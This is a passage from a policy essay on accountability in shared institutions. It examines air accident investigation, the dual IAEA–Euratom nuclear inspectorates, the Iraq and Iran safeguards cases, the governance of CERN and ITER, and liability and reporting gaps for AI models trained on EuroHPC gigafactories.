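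This has a lot to do with how air accidents are investigated. Under German law, BFU's sole aim was to prevent further accidents, and it stated in its report that it was not assigning blame or liability. The controller spoke to the investigators four times and answered all their questions, which he might not have done if they had been preparing a case against him. Switzerland's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau worked under a similar rule in investigating a near miss between an airliner and a small aircraft near Zurich in July 2001.

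Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States all took part in the German investigation, and the report has an appendix for statements that differed from its findings. Because the report was published, outsiders could also check it. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, began by building a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. Nobody could easily do the same for the warnings that passed through American fusion centres in 2020.

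Airlines also have to report dangerous incidents that end harmlessly. The Boeing's operator, for example, required its crews to send the authorities a written report whenever the on-board system ordered a manoeuvre. Proposals for reporting AI incidents borrow from this practice. But a report is of little use if nobody has to act on it, and investigators' recommendations are not binding. Swiss investigators had examined Skyguide's incident of May 2001. If the Swiss regulator had been obliged to say publicly what it would do about controllers working alone, it would have had to defend or end the practice a year before the collision.

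## Nuclear safeguards in Europe: two inspectorates for the same plants

Air accident investigators can only recommend changes, but when nuclear inspectors find a breach, a named body must receive the finding and respond. In most of the European Union, two inspectorates check the same nuclear plants. One belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has members worldwide and is a common model for proposed AI oversight bodies (Hatz, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). The other belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose inspectors work for the European Commission. This arrangement tests the claim that extra layers always weaken accountability. For years its most obvious problem was wasted effort, which the two bodies reduced without merging.

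### What inspectors check

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can measure. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. It should have 320 kg. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, send samples to a laboratory and arrive at 317 kg. Someone may have taken the missing 3 kg, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. A 1% error in measuring the plutonium received would be 5 kg.

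Inspectors judge whether such a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. At a large plant, measurement errors alone can approach a significant quantity, so besides checking the accounts, inspectors put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them and install cameras to record what happens between visits.

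Inspectors check material more often if a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### From an inspector to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors must report any breach by a state to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for materials back. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

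The Director General works under the Board's control but may not take instructions from any government. He also may not withhold an inspector's finding. American fusion centres have no equivalent. Nobody has authority over their whole network, so an analyst who finds a false warning in it has no such official to tell.

The standard safeguards agreement also makes the Board's task easier by letting it act if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board does not have to show that a state has diverted material. A state therefore gains little, at least on paper, by withholding evidence. The Court of Justice later reasoned similarly in the Frontex and Europol cases, where the authorities held the records that a claimant needed.

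The Board has 35 members with one vote each, and most decisions need a simple majority. The General Conference elects 22 of them for two years, and they cannot stand again immediately. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13 for a year at a time from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and often chooses the same ones. Mayhew's history of the disputes over these seats, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), quotes an American description of the chosen countries around 1970 as "11 de facto permanent members". The General Conference repeatedly failed to elect an African country in the early 1960s, so Ghana and Tunisia attended as observers without a vote. A few Board members called this "second-class membership". In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the Board, but in 2026 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

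These arrangements are arguably unfair, but they do not obscure who makes a decision. No member of the Board has a veto, which probably matters more for accountability.

### Why Western Europe has two inspectorates

Euratom's inspectorate is older than the treaty that brought the IAEA into the same plants. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957. Its inspectors check that companies use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared. The Commission can punish a company directly, in serious cases by taking its nuclear material away.

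The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own system, but other countries, notably the Soviet Union, did not want Western Europe to certify itself. When the European states signed the treaty, they said that any agreement with the IAEA would have to leave Euratom's rights intact.

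The compromise was Euratom's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* and five other states, which was signed with the IAEA in 1973 and took effect in February 1977. Euratom collects the accounts from the plants and sends the IAEA the information it needs. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, but it must also make independent measurements and observations. Both must avoid "unnecessary duplication".

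Those two duties conflict, since an independent measurement usually repeats someone else's. Howlett (1990), in *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice*, identified the underlying dispute as whether the IAEA or EURATOM should have primary responsibility for safeguards in Western Europe.

The agreement is clearer about disputes, publication and damages. Five arbitrators can decide disputes about what it means, but they cannot review a finding by the Board that the IAEA is unable to verify a state's material. The IAEA can publish even summarised information about the material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned or Euratom agree. The inspectorates account to governments far more than to the public. The agreement provides for damage claims between Euratom, the states and the IAEA, but gives no remedy to a company whose secrets an inspector leaks.

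### The cost of inspecting everything twice

At first the two bodies either formed joint teams or had Euratom's inspectors do the work while the IAEA's inspectors watched. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes the effort this took. One plant making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides needed 650 person-days of IAEA inspection a year, or almost two inspectors every day. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about 300 would have been enough for both. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

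In April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Euratom's commissioner, António Cardoso e Cunha, agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that an inspector from one body does a task both need, and quality checks allow the other body to rely on the result. They also agreed to share laboratories and equipment. At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors would verify the whole stock once a year and make three shorter visits. One inspector from either body could handle each shorter visit. Euratom's inspectors could install and remove sealed cameras during these visits, and both bodies would review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

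| IAEA inspection effort, in person-days a year | Before the partnership | By about 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290, with a further cut planned |
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All plants under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, so they were describing their own organisation's success. They acknowledge that closing two large facilities accounts for part of the total saving and that the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. Their figures also measure inspectors' time, which is weak evidence of whether the remaining inspections would catch a diversion. But the fall from 450 person-days to 65 at one plant suggests that much of the earlier work had been unnecessary. The IAEA used some of the saved time for inspections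 in the former Soviet Union.

Some of the duplication removed to make these savings was useful. Having two checks helps most when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two laboratories testing separate samples may expose each other's mistakes, but a shared laboratory can give both inspectorates the same wrong result, and a fault in a shared camera can leave both without usable footage.

Blix recognised this danger. In June 1992 he told the Board that he would accept a real partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions. This was a sensible limit, because two inspectors can share equipment and still judge separately what they have seen.

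### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil set up a smaller regional inspectorate, ABACC, in 1991, after decades of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. It sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA then signed an agreement under which the IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions.

A neighbour has a strong motive to inspect carefully. But each country knows the other will inspect its plants in turn, which may encourage both to be lenient. Each also holds two of the four seats on ABACC's commission, so neither can outvote the other. Ozga (2001) found that states negotiating regional nuclear systems gave up desirable controls to protect their economic and political sovereignty. An outside inspectorate helps guard against that kind of bargain.

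### When a second inspectorate adds to accountability

The European arrangement adds to accountability partly because the IAEA reaches its own conclusion. If it only endorsed Euratom's reports, it would repeat any mistake Euratom made, and outsiders would trust the result more than they should. As it is, Euratom has to show its work to an organisation it does not control.

A clear division of tasks also matters. If a camera at a German plant stops recording, both inspectorates should know whose job it was to check it. On the night of the Überlingen collision, Skyguide had a second person available to help the controller, but nobody had told the controller that helping was that person's job. Extra staff help little in that situation, and may do harm if everyone assumes that someone else is checking.

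Inspectors also need a body to report their findings to. IAEA inspectors' findings go through the Director General to the Board, whose members cannot plausibly say that another office is responsible. San Diego's police database has many committees, but none receives a regular independent audit of what federal agents search for.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from counting how often the second inspectorate has caught something the first one missed. The argument for the European system therefore rests more on its design than on a record of successes, and two failures elsewhere show the limits of that design.

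### Iraq: a blind spot that two inspectorates could have shared

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given special powers by the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for a weapon. The IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared material before the war, including at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Some of the secret work had taken place in other buildings on the same site.

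A second inspectorate would probably not have helped, because it would have checked the same declared material against the same accounts and found nothing wrong. Redundancy protects against an inspector's error, but here the problem was in a building that neither inspectorate would have checked.

The problem lay in the powers states had given the IAEA. Agreements of this type required it to ensure safeguards on "all" material in peaceful use, but routine inspections concentrated on particular points in declared plants. Under the test for dilution, the IAEA was answerable for a failure it had limited power to prevent, while the governments that wrote the rules had the power to prevent it.

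In 1997 the Board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare much more, including some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit other locations at short notice and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared uranium. Cooperation with Euratom contributed to these reforms, because the IAEA had tested some of the partnership's cheaper procedures in earlier trials. The EU's members accepted the protocol in three versions: one for 13 countries without nuclear weapons, one for France and one for the United Kingdom (CORDIS, *EU confirms commitment to the strengthening of nuclear safeguards*).

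The protocol narrows the gap in inspections that Iraq had exploited, but no state has to sign it. Iran applied it for some years and stopped in 2021.

### Iran: when a state refuses access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Inspectors had detected uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran had not cooperated with the investigation. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

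The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by that November, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

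The IAEA last estimated Iran's most sensitive stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check it every month but have not been able to verify it since June 2025. The Associated Press reported that they also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

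The statute requires the Board to report a breach to the Security Council, but the Board waited 15 months before voting to do so on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to three with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Another member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto.

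Russia and China did have a veto in the Security Council. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that eight days later they used it to block the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members were in favour. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, urged Iran to grant access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers regarded the Board's referral as largely symbolic because of the two vetoes.

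The same chain had worked better in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recalls that the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The chain had as many layers then as in 2026. It worked better because Russia and China were willing to let the Council act.

Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", though the four Western governments that proposed the referral cite Grossi's view that there is no technical obstacle. Iran's foreign ministry blames the breach on the attacks, but the Board made its original finding a day before the first attack. However, Iran has also objected that others could exploit information about its programme, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for such information. A government that expects more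 bombing has a reason to hide its uranium even if it does not plan to build a weapon, so inspection depends on some confidence that the findings will not be used to choose targets.

Responsibility is not diluted here, because everyone can see who is refusing access and who is blocking a response. Iran can open the sites, and the Board has questioned it, judged it and reported it to a body that can punish it. Enforcement has failed because two states with vetoes do not want it. A second inspectorate would also need Iran's permission to inspect the sites.

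A regional inspectorate can help overcome a refusal to allow inspection if it can turn to a court. Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order an inspection that someone is obstructing, and the president must decide within three days. EU members accepted that power as part of a much wider legal union. Argentina and Brazil gave ABACC nothing comparable, and the IAEA has no court that can order Iran to admit inspectors.

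## Jointly owned research machines: CERN, ITER and EuroHPC

The members of a joint laboratory own the machine they are responsible for, whereas the IAEA needs a state's permission to see that state's plants. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and EuroHPC buys supercomputers for the European Union. The three differ in what their members contribute, which largely determines whether the person in charge can do anything about a late or faulty part.

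| | CERN | ITER | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 European and nearby states | The EU and six countries | The EU, participating states and industry associations |
| What they contribute | Cash, scaled to national income | Mostly finished parts and buildings | Mostly cash, with states matching the EU |
| Who buys the parts | CERN | Seven separate agencies | EuroHPC, or a consortium for the largest AI sites |
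| Who decides | A council with one vote per state | A council that must be unanimous on the biggest questions | A board on which the EU has half the votes |
| Who answers for delay | The Director-General, to the council | The Director-General, to the council; each agency, to its own member | The host, under a contract |

### CERN: cash in a single budget

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Members pay in proportion to their national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of the money, but each state has one vote on the Council. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so no state can block it alone. The Council appoints a Director-General, whose staff design the accelerators, sign the contracts and can move money from one job to another.

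Governments still want contracts for their own companies, and CERN's purchasing rules allow for this. A firm from a country whose companies have won little work can get a contract if its bid was close to the lowest and it agrees to match that price. But CERN runs the competition and can reject the goods.

In 2001 CERN's managers told the Council that the Large Hadron Collider would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned. The Council ordered an outside review. CERN cut other research, borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank and postponed the collider's start. The overrun was embarrassing, but nobody had to work out which country's parts had caused it.

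CERN accepts some parts instead of money. The United States and Japan, which are not members, supplied magnets that squeeze the collider's beams just before they meet. In March 2007 a support inside one of these magnets broke during a pressure test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory responsible, publicly admitted that its engineers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces and that four reviews had missed it too. Technicians made the repair in the tunnel. The mistake was easy to trace to Fermilab, and CERN had tested the magnet before relying on it.

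Accidents can still happen when members pay in cash. In September 2008, a faulty electrical connection between two of the collider's magnets failed, releasing tonnes of helium and stopping the machine for more than a year.

### ITER: paying in parts

ITER's reactor is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a gas hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER's members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe, as host, bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the others 9.1% each, according to ITER. The members deliver nine-tenths of the total as components, systems and buildings.

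Each member has a "domestic agency" with its own staff and budget. The central ITER Organization writes the specification for a part and signs an arrangement with the agency, which then hires a company to make it. The company often asks for changes that would make the part cheaper, and the central designers have to check each one.

When the part arrives and passes inspection, the member receives a fixed number of credits, called "ITER units of account". Physics Today's *Cost increases at fusion project going critical* (2013) explained that India or China gets the same credit for a part as the United States, even if it cost them a half or a third as much to make. As a result, nobody can reliably state the total cost.

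The ITER agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), makes the Director-General responsible for safety and for the quality of the components. But the members supply those components through their agencies, which do not take orders from him. If an agency is late, he can complain to the ITER Council, where that agency's member has a seat. The Council must be unanimous to set the total budget, change the cost shares or replace the Director-General. It decides most other questions by a vote weighted by contributions.

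The reactor's vacuum vessel was particularly awkward. Europe was originally to make seven of its nine sections and South Korea two. The manufacturers used different techniques and allowed different margins of error, but the central organisation had to join the sections. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, an essay he wrote soon after becoming Director-General in 2015, Bigot described an almost endless exchange between the organisation, the agencies and their suppliers that had already cost tens of millions of euros. When problems arose, they argued about who should pay. He concluded that ITER's main problem was that nobody had clear authority over the whole project.

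If a Korean factory welds a section badly, there is no dilution, because Korea's agency can prevent this and has to answer to Korea's government. But if two sections each meet their maker's standards and don't fit together, the Director-General has to answer for that, although he could not make the two manufacturers work in the same way. The Council could have required that, but no outside forum could call the whole Council to account. Each government could question only its own delegates, none of whom could have changed the arrangement alone. This comes close to dilution, and the division of work among the members was a direct cause.

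It also made national oversight harder. In May 2013 four American senators asked GAO to find out what ITER would cost the United States. GAO reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy's estimates could not serve as a baseline, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule. The Senate could summon American officials, but they did not control that schedule.

### Why the members chose to supply parts

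The members knew this would be inefficient. Richard Hawryluk, a former deputy director-general of ITER, told Physics Today that they had accepted the inefficiency, at their own expense, to develop their science and industry. If fusion power ever becomes a business, a country whose companies have built reactor magnets will have an advantage over one that only sent money. Each member also pays for only part of the machine but can use all the intellectual property the project produces.

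The magnets are the best evidence for this approach. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium-tin strand the magnets needed. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's current Director-General, reported in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025) that nine suppliers in six ITER members had made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, peaking at 100 tonnes a year. He has an interest in presenting this as a success, but the magnets were built, the last of them in 2025.

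Supplying parts also protects members from each other's overspending. The credit for each part is fixed, so a member whose factory overspends has to cover the excess itself. Under a shared cash budget, the other six would help to pay. But a late section of the vessel can still hold up work for everyone, and the member responsible does not automatically compensate the others for the extra months of salaries and storage.

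Spending at home is probably also easier to defend in a national parliament, although it did not satisfy the US Senate.

### The management assessment of 2013

The ITER agreement requires an independent assessor to examine the organisation's management every two years, with full access to its staff and records. This is a stronger right of inspection than anyone has over American fusion centres or San Diego's police database. However, the assessor reports only to the Council.

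William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third assessment. Science (2014) reported his team's finding that political considerations often swayed the Council's votes and that it acted only when unanimous, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. Waiting for unanimity gave every member a veto, even where the agreement required only a weighted vote. Domestic agencies sometimes bypassed the central managers and used Council delegates to put pressure on them.

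ITER also had too many senior managers, partly because their nationalities had to reflect the division of funding. Bigot later wrote that its deputy directors-general had acted as official representatives of their members as well as running departments. A manager in that position has to answer to both ITER and their own member when that member delivers a part late.

The Council restricted the report to a few senior people. Robert Iotti, its chair, explained that outsiders unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might take the project for a major failure. The executive summary soon leaked to The New Yorker. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported the summary's warning that the project "is in a malaise and could drift out of control".

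Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) recorded that the ITER Council unanimously approved reforms on 13 February 2014 in response to every recommendation. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, with much less effect. In April 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove the $150 million the US government had requested for ITER for the following year. Iotti said the Council's attitude had changed and that it took the criticism seriously this time. The threat to funding must have helped, since the 2011 assessment had given the Council much of the same information.

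Osamu Motojima, then the Director-General, said he agreed with the recommendations and complained that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people because of their nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. If Iotti was right, changing the rules would not have been enough without a director more willing to resist that pressure.

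### What changed in 2015

Bigot took the job on condition that he have full authority over the project. ITER (2015) announced a new executive project board that brought the central managers together with the domestic agencies. It met at least once a month to settle disputes. Teams of 20 to 50 people from the centre and the agencies took over technical problems such as those with the vessel.

The Director-General also got a reserve fund, to which every member contributed in proportion to its share. Before this, a small design change could start an argument about which agency should pay for it. With the fund, he could pay for the change and let the work continue. Bigot thought the fund should be about a fifth of fabrication costs. By December 2015, according to Bigot (2015), the Director-General had full authority to make technical decisions in the interest of the project.

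The members made these changes without amending the treaty, and the agencies remained legally independent. Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency, adopted its own reform plan at the same time, according to its *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The agency's acting director was Barabaschi, who later became head of ITER.

After the reforms, the centre still depended on its members. In ITER's 2023 annual report, the Council acknowledged that the next schedule "critically depends on the timely delivery of in-kind components".

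### The newest schedule and the causes of delay

In 2016 ITER adopted a plan for the reactor to start in 2025. By October 2020 it was publicly admitting that this was impossible. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) set out a new plan:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025: a brief, low-energy test | 2034: start of 27 months of research |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
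| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for high fusion power | 2035 | 2039 |

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* calculated the delay in its headline from the two starting dates. The cost increase is Barabaschi's own estimate, but the delay looks worse than it is, because the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value. The later milestones are delayed by three or four years. The delay is far longer against the original 2006 plan, which had the reactor starting in 2016.

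Some causes of ITER's delays and cost overruns have little to do with who belongs to it. The Covid-19 pandemic closed factories and delayed shipping. Workers had to replace a thermal shield's cooling pipes after inspectors traced three leaks to stress corrosion cracking. The original cost estimate assumed low Canadian wages because Canada was then bidding to host the reactor. Metal prices later rose, and no one had built a tokamak nearly this large. A single country would have struggled with most of this too. Steven Cowley, then head of Britain's fusion laboratory, pointed out in 2013 that some European nuclear power stations were running more than twice over budget with a familiar technology.

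The faulty edges of the vacuum vessel's sections are harder to classify. They were the wrong shape for welding, and workers had to build them up with new metal and machine them again. Any manufacturer can make this kind of mistake, but ITER lists "project culture" among the sources of its quality problems, and the assessors had warned years earlier about relations between the centre and the agencies.

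ITER is also hard to compare with CERN's collider, because CERN had been building accelerators for decades, whereas ITER had to create an organisation, a design and a nuclear site at the same time. The comparison suggests that delays are harder to manage when members contribute parts instead of money, but it cannot show how many of ITER's lost years this caused.

In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator halted assembly of ITER because of concerns about radiation shielding. It didn't have to ask the Council or get the other members' consent, because the ITER agreement subjects the organisation to French nuclear safety law, despite its immunities as an international body.

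An injured person would find it harder to get compensation. The organisation must pay for damage it is legally liable for, but it keeps its immunity unless the Council unanimously waives it. If the bill exceeds its insurance and annual budget, the Council must also agree unanimously to raise the money. Under the agreement, membership does not make any member liable for what the organisation does, which is the opposite of California's rule for joint authorities.

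In November 2024, ITER (2024) announced that its Council had endorsed the new plan's overall approach but wanted lower risks and costs. By late 2025 the Council had signalled its approval of the schedule, and of spending up to 2028 if the members' governments agreed. Barabaschi reported that the project was then on time and within budget, measured against the 2024 plan. The Council praised progress again in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

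But the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, found that Fusion for Energy had not kept track of the new legal, technical and financial risks, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. Assembly is now due to finish in 2035, ten years later than planned, and the whole project in 2059 instead of 2042. The agency monitored risks to construction but paid less attention to its own need to reorganise and its heavy use of outside contractors. The auditors can inspect only Europe's part of the project, which is nearly half of it.

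### EuroHPC: owners, hosts and users

A late reactor mainly wastes money and time, but people can misuse a supercomputer even when it works perfectly. The EU set up EuroHPC for supercomputing in 2018 as a joint undertaking, a public body through which the EU, states and industry fund research together. Its members include countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Turkey, and associations of technology companies. The EU has half the votes on the governing board and the participating states have the other half. The associations appoint advisers but do not vote.

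National computing centres usually host EuroHPC's supercomputers. EuroHPC owns LUMI, for example, but a Finnish state company hosts it. The EU paid about half the cost and controls about half the computing time, while Finland and its partner countries divide the rest. Researchers apply for time from the EU's share, and experts judge their proposals. Since 2024 EuroHPC has also supported "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical help for companies and researchers who want to train AI models.

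This arrangement avoids ITER's main difficulty, which is assembling parts that its seven members ordered separately. A commercial supplier delivers the finished computer under one contract.

### The 2026 rules for AI gigafactories

In January 2026 the EU changed EuroHPC's rules to allow much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. The European Parliament had backed its own version in December 2025 by 604 votes to 37. That version defined a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors (European Parliament, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*, 2025). The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the version that became law, gives no number in its definition.

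Private money has a much bigger role in these sites. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which may include the companies that supply the equipment, pays the rest of that cost and all the running costs. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU could pay €680 million, the states the same, and the consortium €2.64 billion.

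For at least five years, EuroHPC owns the part of the equipment that the EU paid for. The EU can instead promise to buy computing time of the same value, without any ownership share. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to their contributions. The EU's share is free for public bodies, for small and growing companies' own innovation work and for industrial users doing EU-funded research.

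The voting rules depend on what the board is deciding. To choose a consortium, it needs the agreement of the EU and of at least 55% of the participating EU members, representing 65% of their population. Norway and Turkey have no vote on this. For decisions about an individual gigafactory's public governance body, the EU has half the votes and the states share the other half in proportion to what they have paid. A decision needs 75% of all votes. If only one state has contributed, it and the EU can each block a decision. If two states have paid equal amounts, each has 25% of the votes, so the EU needs the support of only one.

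The public governance body consists of the European Commission and the states that fund the site. Any change of ownership or major change of purpose needs its approval, as does any deal giving sensitive access to users from outside the EU. Otherwise the consortium runs the site as it sees fit, and a customer's plan to train a model does not need the body's approval.

A gigafactory can also be spread over several countries, with each host "severally responsible" to the EU for the money it has received. If the Spanish host of a joint site misspends €50 million, the EU cannot demand the sum from the Portuguese host under this rule. The hosts must agree among themselves how to divide other liabilities. This arrangement protects a careful host from a careless partner, but unlike the Europol rule it does not help an outsider who cannot tell which host caused damage.

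### What the auditors have found

The European Court of Auditors approved the 2024 accounts of all the EU's joint undertakings but still had reservations, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). The joint undertakings had about 800 staff and paid out €3.2 billion that year. Approval means that the accounts are reliable and the payments followed the rules, but it does not cover what people did with the computers.

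The auditors were more critical of EU spending on AI as a whole. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* described their finding that no EU body coordinated the projects. The EU had paid for three projects to classify types of AI, through three different channels. Some of this overlap costs little, and duplication can be useful, as Europe's two nuclear inspectorates show, but somebody has to compare the three classifications before they can serve as checks on one another.

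### If a model trained on a shared machine causes harm

Suppose a start-up gets some of the EU's computing time at a gigafactory for free and uses it to train a language model. It sells the model to hospitals, which use it to summarise patients' notes. One summary leaves out a patient's allergy, and she receives a drug that injures her. EuroHPC owns some of the gigafactory's processors, the consortium owns the others, and a host runs them all.

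The hosting agreement between EuroHPC and the company that represents the consortium deals mainly with what the two owe each other. The host must provide the promised quality of service and send the governing board an audit report every January on how users spent the EU's computing time. The agreement must also, "where appropriate", list the liability conditions for operating the site, so the two sides could settle in advance who pays if a fire destroys the processors. The patient is not a party to the agreement, and the 2026 rules do not require it to give her a claim.

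She could try to sue EuroHPC outside the contract, because it must compensate for damage that its staff cause. As with Frontex, she would have to prove a serious breach of a rule protecting individuals and a direct link to her injury. Giving computing time to a start-up is very unlikely to meet that standard. A claim against the host would fall under national law and would probably fail for a similar reason. It would be stronger if the host's poor security had let an intruder tamper with the model.

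The EU's AI Act puts most of the relevant duties on the start-up, as the "provider" that places the model on the market. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the start-up must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The hospitals have their own duties if the Act classes their system as high-risk. EuroHPC and the host do not become providers merely by supplying processors.

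Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of this money goes to the patient. For compensation she would rely on national law, including the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under those rules she would have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the start-up was careless. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Processors used only for training are probably not a component of the finished product, so the host would not usually share this liability.

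In this case responsibility is not diluted. The start-up could have tested its model on patients' notes, and both a court and a regulator can hold it to account. The patient may still get no compensation if the start-up has no money or insurance, since the rules do not require the machine's wealthier owners to pay instead.

Finding out that someone has trained a dangerous model is a harder problem. If a gigafactory has 100,000 processors, the EU's 17% share is 17,000 of them. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second each, they would take about 17 days to reach 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold for the AI Act's most heavily regulated class of models. A start-up could therefore train such a model entirely on free public computing time.

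The start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If it does not, the host is the party most likely to notice, because one customer has occupied thousands of processors for weeks. But the AI Act does not require the host to tell anyone. The audit report might not reach the governing board until the following January, and the 2026 rules do not require the report to describe individual models.

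The board could fix this for the EU's share of computing time without new legislation. Because it sets the conditions for using that share, it could require users to declare large training runs in advance and hosts to report them. The board does not set conditions for the time that the consortium sells to its own customers, which could be about two-thirds of the total. A reporting duty for that time would have to go into the hosting agreement, and the consortium would have to accept it.

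The Commission also has two jobs that may conflict. It casts the EU's votes in EuroHPC, which exists partly to help European companies build large models, and it enforces the AI Act against the companies that build them. Its digital policy department does both. The American regulator that both promoted and policed oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had a similar conflict. A regulator outside the Commission's digital policy department would have less reason to be lenient with a start-up that EuroHPC had supported.

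## What experiments and surveys show about shared responsibility

The cases differ in too many ways to show whether adding members generally weakens accountability. CERN and ITER have different voting rules, but they also have different machines, budgets and histories. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the number of people who share a task or who takes the decision. Political scientists can compare many elections or count how often politicians blame different people or bodies. People often do less when they share a task, but that does not mean the task is less likely to get done.

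### The volunteer's dilemma

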